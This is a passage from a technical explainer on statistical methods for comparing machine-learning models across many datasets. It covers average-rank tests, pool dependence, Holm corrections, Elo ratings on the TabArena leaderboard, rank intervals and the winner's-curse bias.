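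A *critical-difference diagram* shows this result by marking each model's average rank on an axis and joining models that do not differ significantly with a thick bar. At the 10% level, one bar joins the default version to the version with tuned pruning, and another joins tuned pruning to the two better versions. Tuned pruning can't be equal to both the default and the better two, because the default differs significantly from the better two. Demšar concludes that the data are not sufficient to tell which group tuned pruning belongs to.

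The critical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. For 12 models, it is 5.3 ranks with ten tasks and 0.37 ranks with 2,000. These values are valid only if the tasks are independent.

### The same two models in a different pool

Suppose a new model, A, and an existing model, B, each win 10 of 20 tasks, always by 0.80 to 0.78. Both have an average rank of 1.5, and every paired test gives a p-value of 1. The researchers then add three weakened versions of A, each with some component removed:

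| Model | AUC on A's 10 wins | AUC on B's 10 wins | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 (1) | 0.780 (2) | 1.5 |
| A, weakened slightly | 0.795 (2) | 0.775 (3) | 2.5 |
| A, weakened more | 0.790 (3) | 0.770 (4) | 3.5 |
| A, weakened most | 0.785 (4) | 0.765 (5) | 4.5 |
| B | 0.780 (5) | 0.800 (1) | 3.0 |

The gap between A and B is now 1.5 ranks, because B falls to fifth on tasks where A beats it, while A falls only to second where B wins. The critical difference for five models and 20 tasks is 2.728 × √(30/120) = 1.36, so A is significantly better than B under the Nemenyi test, although neither model's AUCs have changed. Adding weakened versions of B instead would reverse the result.

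Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) describe this pattern in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* and point out that it can easily arise when a paper includes variants of its own method. Other models can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, they made B better than A by 1.5 standard deviations and added three models that were far better than both. A sign test on A and B detected the difference 94% of the time, but the test on average ranks detected it only 4.6% of the time. The formula for the critical difference assumes that A and B could take any of the five ranks, but they almost always ranked in the last two places.

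The problem also occurs with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, pooling them with every possible pair from five other classifiers. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten pools, even though their own results were the same in every pool.

### Pairwise tests and the multi-comparison matrix

Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Wilcoxon or sign test on each pair, with a correction such as Holm's. The p-value for naive Bayes against hidden naive Bayes is then 0.0002 in every pool. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, had already studied more powerful corrections than Nemenyi's for comparing all pairs. Many critical-difference diagrams now draw the bars from Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction but still order the models by average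 rank.

On the C4.5 table, this change of test makes one difference significant at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon p-value for the default version against tuned leaf size is 0.0073, and Holm's method multiplies it by six to give 0.044. The next smallest p-value, for the default against both settings tuned, is 0.012, which becomes 0.062.

Holm's correction also depends on which models are in the pool, because it uses the number of tests and the other p-values. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) compared four time-series classifiers alongside 3,876 different sets of four others. Depending on the set, the original four showed one of four patterns of significant differences. The most common pattern appeared with 1,876 sets and the rarest with 123.

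Some researchers prefer not to correct for multiple comparisons. They argue that the error rate for each pair matters more than the rate for a whole study, and that a researcher could add models until a rival's lead is no longer significant. But without a correction, a large table of similar models will usually contain false positives. Holm's method changes only the significance threshold, and a pair's uncorrected p-value stays the same no matter which other models are compared. If a paper reports both uncorrected and corrected p-values and states which comparisons were corrected together, readers can apply a different correction.

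Their *multi-comparison matrix* has a row and a column for each model. Each cell gives the mean difference, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Here are four of the ten pairs from their example, which compares the accuracy of five classifiers on 108 datasets:

| Pair | Mean difference | Wins, ties, losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET, ROCKET | +0.0119 | 63, 10, 35 | 0.0023 |
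| MultiROCKET, H-InceptionTime | +0.0127 | 60, 12, 36 | 0.0149 |
| H-InceptionTime, InceptionTime | +0.0033 | 51, 21, 36 | 0.0489 |
| ROCKET, H-InceptionTime | +0.0008 | 51, 8, 49 | 0.7452 |

Holm's correction for all ten pairs raises the p-values of 0.0149 and 0.0489 to 0.060 and 0.147. The matrix orders the models by mean score, so adding or removing a model cannot change the order of two others. Its weakness is its size, since twelve models need 66 different cells and 99 would need 4,851.

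### Win rates and Elo ratings

TabArena is a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) launched it with 16 models and 51 datasets, and by November 2026 it had 99 methods, according to *TabAbax* (2026). On each dataset, the leaderboard compares every pair of methods, and the method with the better score wins. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is the AUC.

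*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, compress all these wins and losses into one number per model. The ratings R are the values that best fit the observed results under this model:

Pr(i beats j) = 1 / [1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)]

An Elo gap of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64% for the higher-rated model, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. Only the gaps affect these win rates, so one model's rating can be fixed at any value. TabArena sets the rating of a default random forest at 1,000.

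Like average ranks, Elo ratings depend on the pool. In the example with A, B and three weakened versions of A, the fitted ratings put A about 300 points above B. That gap implies that A beats B on 85% of tasks, but A actually wins 50%. A is rated higher because it always beats its weakened versions, while B beats them only half the time. Ratings from different pools are therefore not comparable. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports one set of ratings for four versions of its own model and another on the full benchmark, and notes that the two sets should not be compared.

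One rating per model also can't match every pair's win rate exactly. In *TILE* (2026), a method for tables that contain text has a rating of 1,408, and its strongest rival has 1,158. The gap implies an 81% win rate, but the method won 90% of their 500 contests. The direct win rate is therefore a better way to compare two particular models.

Elo ratings also count a win by 0.0001 the same as a win by 0.10. One remedy is to count small differences as draws. evaluma's software tutorial *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance* does this for four models on seven datasets. Counting differences of up to 0.05 as draws changes 10 of the 42 contests and lowers the leader's rating from 1,312 to 1,224. The practical threshold, δ, is a natural cut-off.

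TabArena also reports *improvability*, which measures the size of the gap to the best method. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for one dataset:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error × 100%

If the error is 1 − AUC, a model with an AUC of 0.94 has an improvability of 83% when the best method has 0.99, but a model with 0.60 has only 12.5% when the best has 0.65, although both trail by 0.05. Improvability therefore gives much more weight to gains near an AUC of 1, and it changes when a new best method joins the pool. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the leaderboard showed five summary measures, with Elo as the main one and improvability second. The choice of measure does not always change a model's rank. For example, TabAbax came 12th of 99 on all five across the 38 classification datasets.

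### Leaders that usually lose

A model can have the highest mean score and still lose to every rival on most datasets. In the evaluma tutorial, model A scores about 0.97 on two datasets where its three rivals score below 0.09, and about 0.50 on the other five, where all three rivals do better. Its mean of 0.633 is the highest, with the next model at 0.539, but it ranks third by Elo.

*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) measures how often this happens on real leaderboards by checking every pair among the top 20 models on each of ten benchmarks, or among all the models if there were fewer than 20. The benchmark most similar to tables of clinical tasks is TabArena's set of 30 datasets with binary outcomes, scored by AUC. In 38% of its 190 model pairs, the model with the better mean won on 60% of the datasets or fewer. In 28% of pairs, the mean gain was at most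 0.2 standard deviations of the per-dataset differences. In 59%, removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer could reverse the order. At least one of these checks failed for 61% of the pairs.

The removal check is strict because it drops the datasets that most favour the leader. If the differences are normally distributed, removing the best fifth reverses the order whenever the mean gain is below 0.35 standard deviations. On 30 datasets, a gain of that size gives a t-statistic of about 1.9, so the check is about as strict as a 5% significance test. On 1,000 tasks, the same gain would give a t-statistic of 11 but still fail the check.

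Head-to-head results can also run in a circle. Suppose 300 tasks fall into three equal groups:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Suppose model A beats B on 200 of 300 tasks, B beats C on 200 and C beats A on 200. Each result is highly significant by a sign test, but the wins form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. Average ranks and Elo ratings make the three models exactly equal, which hides the clear winner in each pair. Mean AUCs can't form a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order, but here all three are 0.80. It is more useful in this case to choose a model for each group of tasks.

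### Magnitude-aware ranks and rank intervals

Two proposals from 2026 try to improve on plain ranks. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, multiply each model's rank on a task by a weight that grows as its score approaches the worst one:

weight = (best score − worst score) / (score − worst score)

If three models have AUCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.70, the middle one has a weighted rank of 2 × 1.05 = 2.1. If its AUC is 0.75 instead, its weighted rank is 2 × 4 = 8. The last-placed model would have an infinite weight, so a separate rule gives it a finite penalty. Weighted ranks reflect the size of the differences, but they depend even more on which models are in the pool. Lowering the worst AUC from 0.70 to 0.50 reduces the weighted rank of the model with an AUC of 0.75 from 8 to 3.2.

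Rajabinasab and colleagues tested MARS only on six simulated scenarios. In one, model A beats model B by 0.95 to 0.50 on 20 datasets and loses by 0.94 to 0.95 on 20 others. Average ranks can't separate the two, while the weighted ranks favour A. In the most realistic scenario, with eight models and 40 datasets, one model has a true accuracy of 0.92 and another 0.85, each with independent noise of 0.02 per dataset. The better model should win on about 99% of datasets, and the standard test separates the two, but MARS finds no significant difference. The researchers present this as extra information about how close the models might be, but it looks more like a loss of power.

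Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, instead estimate which ranks a model might have on a new task. The steps are:

1. On each task, test every pair of models and apply Holm's correction to each model's tests.
2. Give each model a range of ranks for that task. Its best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.
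3. Collect a model's ranges from all the tasks, and take a low percentile of the best possible ranks and a high percentile of the worst possible ranks.

The result is a *prediction interval*, so it does not narrow as tasks are added. A wide interval can mean that the model's true rank varies between tasks or that the individual tasks are too noisy to rank it. On TabArena, with 44 models, the neural network RealMLP and the tree-based method CatBoost have identical intervals, but CatBoost's rank is uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's is precise on some and uncertain on others.

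In simulations where some models were tied, the ranges for single tasks contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for bootstrap ranges. Neuhof and Benjamini also tested the prediction intervals on 15 language models, using 47 subjects of a knowledge test to predict ranks on ten others. Average coverage was above the guaranteed level for every model, but they had set that level at only 45% to keep the intervals short, so the guarantee is much weaker than that of the usual 95% intervals.

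The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones and that the tests within each task are valid. TabArena ran paired t-tests on scores from cross-validation folds, whose training sets overlap, so it probably found too many differences and reported ranges that are too narrow.

### The winner's score is too high

The model at the top of a list is usually there partly by luck, so its score overestimates its performance. For k equally good models with normally distributed errors, the expected excess is:

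excess = c × SE × √(1 − r)

where SE is the standard error of one model's score, r is the correlation between two models' scores, and c is the expected maximum of k standard normal values. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.63 for 12 and 2.5 for 99. Errors that the models share cancel, as they do in a paired difference. The excess is smaller if one model is clearly better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides the winner.

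The bias is worse when researchers choose a winner for each task. Suppose 12 equally good models predict 1,741 diseases, with a standard error of 0.02 per AUC and a correlation of 0.9 between models. The highest observed AUC for each disease will be about 0.010 above the true value on average. Choosing the best model for each disease would therefore seem to give a gain of 0.010 over using any one model for all of them. With so many diseases, that gain would be highly significant, but it would disappear on new patients.

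The cleanest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of patients and measure it on another. Erickson and colleagues did this for tuning in TabArena. They tried up to 201 settings per method, chose among them by cross-validation within the training data, and scored the choice on separate test folds. This removes the bias from choosing settings but not from choosing the top method on the leaderboard. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that researchers often select algorithms because they do well on a public benchmark, so p-values from that benchmark apply to its results but are poor evidence about new data.

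Without fresh patients, the bounds of Rink and Brannath account for the selection. A task bootstrap can also estimate the bias from the choice of tasks. Each round picks the winner on the drawn tasks and measures its gain on the roughly 37% of tasks left out. Related tasks should be drawn or left out together, and the estimate still ignores chance effects from the patients that all the tasks share. A rank interval does not solve the problem because, as Neuhof and Benjamini note, coverage for each model separately is not enough to support selection after ranking.

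Selecting tasks can make a pointless method look better than the standard one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a deliberately pointless method that discards the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. On all 20 hand-picked datasets, it has a lower error than the standard method, by up to 0.068, and a sign test would give a p-value of about 2 in a million. On the full archive of 85 datasets, it wins by at least one percentage point on only 19, and on one dataset its accuracy is 23 points lower.
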